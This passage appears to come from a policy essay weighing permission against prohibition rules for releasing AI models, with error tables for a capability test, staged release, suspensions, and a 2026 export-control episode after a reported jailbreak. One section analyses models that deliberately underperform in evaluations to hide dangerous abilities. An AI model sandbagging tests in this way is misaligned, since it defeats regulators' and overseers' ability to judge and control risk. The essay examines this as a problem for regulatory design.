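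The agency may also make mistakes or abuse its power. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company switched off both models for all customers. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

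Ball writes in *Leviathan Waking* that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. It was unclear how serious the jailbreak was or exactly what officials had asked Anthropic to do, so outsiders could not tell whether the suspension was a false positive. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from a US think tank, describes the result as a licensing system in practice, whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration.

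This episode is good evidence of the danger of overreach, but weaker evidence against permission rules, because no such rule was in force. Ball contrasts it with drug approval by the FDA, which can reject a drug only for reasons listed in a statute, must explain its decisions in writing and is subject to appeals. Ball does not want an FDA for AI, but *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar point in favour of requiring approval before release, arguing that the approval procedures would protect developers. Procedure probably matters more here than who bears the burden of persuasion. But a permission rule does not guarantee good procedure. Makers of flavoured e-cigarettes, for example, had to guess what evidence the FDA wanted.

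### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in 2024 that drug approval is a poor fit for advanced AI in several ways. The product is hard to define, and assigning probabilities to harms nobody has seen before is even harder. Harm from AI can also spread from one system or person to others, and several companies may share responsibility for the finished system.

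A drug company sells the same chemical it tested, but an AI developer may test a model in March, change its safeguards in April and in May sell access to another company that connects it to new tools. Requiring a new application for every change would give the agency far too much to review, while requiring none would soon leave the approval covering a product that no longer exists. One way to handle this is to allow for a year of improvements, as Buhl and colleagues' sketch does, but someone must estimate how large those improvements will be.

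Drug trials also measure harm in the people who take the drug. A trial of an AI model can show how it helps its users, but the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the model may never have used it. These difficulties count against simply copying the FDA, but they favour prohibition less clearly, because a government that had to prove a model dangerous would also need to define the model and predict its harms.

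### Three rules for 100 models

The size of the trade-off depends on the models being tested. Suppose developers submit 100 models to the 200-task test, with the limit at 50 percent. Ten are dangerous, with a true success rate of 55 percent, and 90 are safe, with a true rate of 40 percent. The table shows the average number of mistakes under three rules.

| Rule | Agency stops a model that scores | Safe models wrongly stopped | Dangerous models wrongly cleared |
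|---|---|---|---|
| Permission at 95% confidence | Above 44.2% | 10 | 0.01 |
| Cut-off at the limit | Above 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Prohibition at 95% confidence | Above 55.8% | Almost 0 | 6 |

Permission does less harm than prohibition if clearing a dangerous model is more than about 1.7 times as bad as stopping a safe one. It does less harm than the middle rule only if clearing a dangerous model is more than about 13 times as bad as stopping a safe one, because the middle rule already stops most dangerous models. Prohibition at 95 percent is hard to defend here because it does less harm than the middle rule only if stopping a safe model is more than about 29 times as bad as clearing a dangerous one.

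The next table changes one assumption at a time. The first figure in each pair is for permission, and the second is for the middle rule. The last column shows how many wrongful refusals one wrongly cleared model must outweigh for permission to do less harm.

| Assumption | Safe models wrongly stopped | Dangerous models wrongly cleared | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 and 0.2 | 0.01 and 0.8 | 13 |
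| 1 model in 100 is dangerous | 11 and 0.2 | 0.001 and 0.08 | 140 |
| 50 models in 100 are dangerous | 6 and 0.1 | 0.05 and 4 | 1.5 |
| Safe models have a true rate of 45% | 53 and 7 | 0.01 and 0.8 | 60 |
| The test has 100 tasks | 32 and 2 | 0.04 and 1.6 | 20 |
| The test has 800 tasks | 0.002 and 0 | 0 and 0.02 | Less than 0.1 |

If dangerous models are rare, a permission rule wrongly stops many safe models for each dangerous one it keeps out. As AI improves, more models will exceed any fixed limit, which strengthens the case for permission. A better test also strengthens it. With 800 tasks, developers in the example can prove that nearly every safe model is safe, so the rule burdens them with little beyond the price of the test. But if most safe models are only just below the limit, a permission rule stops many of them even with a fairly good test.

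A legislature could also choose a cut-off between these three. Suppose that refusing a safe model loses $1 billion, and that releasing a dangerous one creates a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 billion. Wrongly clearing a model is then 100 times as bad as wrongly stopping one. In the original example, the best cut-off would be about 45.5 percent, and its mistakes would do as much harm as 8.5 wrongful refusals, compared with 11 under permission and 78 under the middle rule. The permission cut-off of 44.2 percent would be best only if wrongly clearing a model were about 480 times as bad as wrongly stopping one.

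These figures leave out the value lost while models wait for review. If a review reduces the value of each approved model by a tenth, delaying the 80 safe models that pass loses as much value as another 8 wrongful refusals, and the break-even between permission and prohibition rises from 1.7 to about 3.1. The figures also leave out any harm that dangerous models do while the government is still testing them, and this omission makes prohibition look worse than it should.

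### Models that underperform in tests

All three rules work much worse if models hide their abilities. If five of the ten dangerous models deliberately score like the safe ones, the agency clears an average of 4.4 dangerous models under permission, 5.4 under the middle rule and 8 under prohibition. A longer test does not help. With 800 tasks, the agency clears all five of the models that hide their abilities under permission, because their low scores look like strong proof of safety.

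The burden of proof can still matter here. Under a permission rule, the agency could require the developer to show that the model was performing as well as it could, for example by training it on some of the tasks and testing it again. Under a prohibition rule, the government would have to prove that the model was hiding capabilities, probably with less access to it. This may be the best argument for permission, because developers know most about how they trained their models. But if developers also have no reliable way to show whether a model is hiding capabilities, the agency must choose between accepting doubtful scores and refusing nearly everything.

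### A screen that shifts the burden

A regulator can reduce both errors by asking for more evidence only when a result is unclear. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

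An AI regulator could clear models that score below 44.2 percent on the 200-task test and stop those that score above 55.8 percent. In the original example, about 16 of the 100 models would score between these thresholds. Their developers would then have to prove, with 95 percent confidence on 800 new tasks, that the model's true rate is below 50 percent. The regulator would still wrongly clear only about 0.01 dangerous models, but would now stop almost no safe ones. The testing would take about 33,000 task attempts, compared with 80,000 if every model took the longer test.

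The result is less impressive if the safe models have a true rate of 45 percent, because about 53 of them would need the longer test and 6 would fail it. The second chance also raises the probability that a model with a true rate exactly at the 50 percent limit would pass, from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent. A regulator could correct this by demanding more confidence at each stage. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute to choose which models to examine first.

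### Temporary suspension

A temporary suspension may require evidence as strong as a permanent ban does. A mistaken suspension harms the developer less than a mistaken ban, but a short suspension may also prevent less harm. If a dangerous model would do the same amount of damage every month, limiting the suspension to one month reduces both harms in Kaplan's formula in proportion, so the required probability stays the same.

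Weaker evidence is enough to justify a temporary ban when most of the harm would come at once, such as when a developer is about to publish a model's weights. Suppose that permanently banning a safe model would be as bad as releasing a dangerous one. A permanent ban is then justified if the model is more than 50 percent likely to be dangerous. If delaying a safe model for a month would be only a tenth as bad, and the same delay would prevent all the harm from a dangerous one, the threshold for a delay is about 9 percent. This assumes that the agency can find out within the month whether the model is dangerous. It could run thousands of automated tasks in that time, but probably not a trial of whether novices can make a virus.

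A suspension should therefore have an end date, and the agency should state what it suspects, which test would settle the matter, and who must run it.

### Release in stages

A developer can also release a model to a few users first and extend access as evidence accumulates. This keeps early mistakes small and shows how people use the model. However, a small group reveals little about rare harms. If 10,000 people use a model without serious misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. Among 100 million users, that would be 30,000 cases. The first users are also usually people the developer trusts, so their behavior is a poor guide to what criminals would do.

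About two months before the dispute over Fable, Anthropic gave a small group access to an earlier Mythos model. Fable was a commercial version with strong safeguards, and the jailbreak came to light within days of its release. Trusted users of the earlier model could probably have revealed little about safeguards that Anthropic designed for the public. Developers must therefore use each stage of release to test the protections that the next stage will rely on, for instance by paying outsiders to attack them.

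*Certified Safe* proposes starting regulation even earlier. A developer would need authorisation before training a very large model, would agree the required tests with the regulator during training, and could release the model only on stated conditions. These controls would address theft and dangerous use inside the company, which a rule about public release would miss. They would also give the agency more chances to be wrong. If each of three checkpoints wrongly stopped 5 percent of safe models, and the errors were independent, about 14 percent of safe models would never reach the public.

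The burden of proof could instead depend on how easily the developer can reverse each step. While a model runs on the developer's own computers, with monitoring and a working shutdown mechanism, the government could bear the burden of justifying a restriction. Before publishing the weights, the developer would have to prove that the model is safe enough without those controls. Hosted models could still do irreversible harm, so the government would also need the power to suspend them. For the most dangerous capabilities, a legislature might reasonably require permission from the start.
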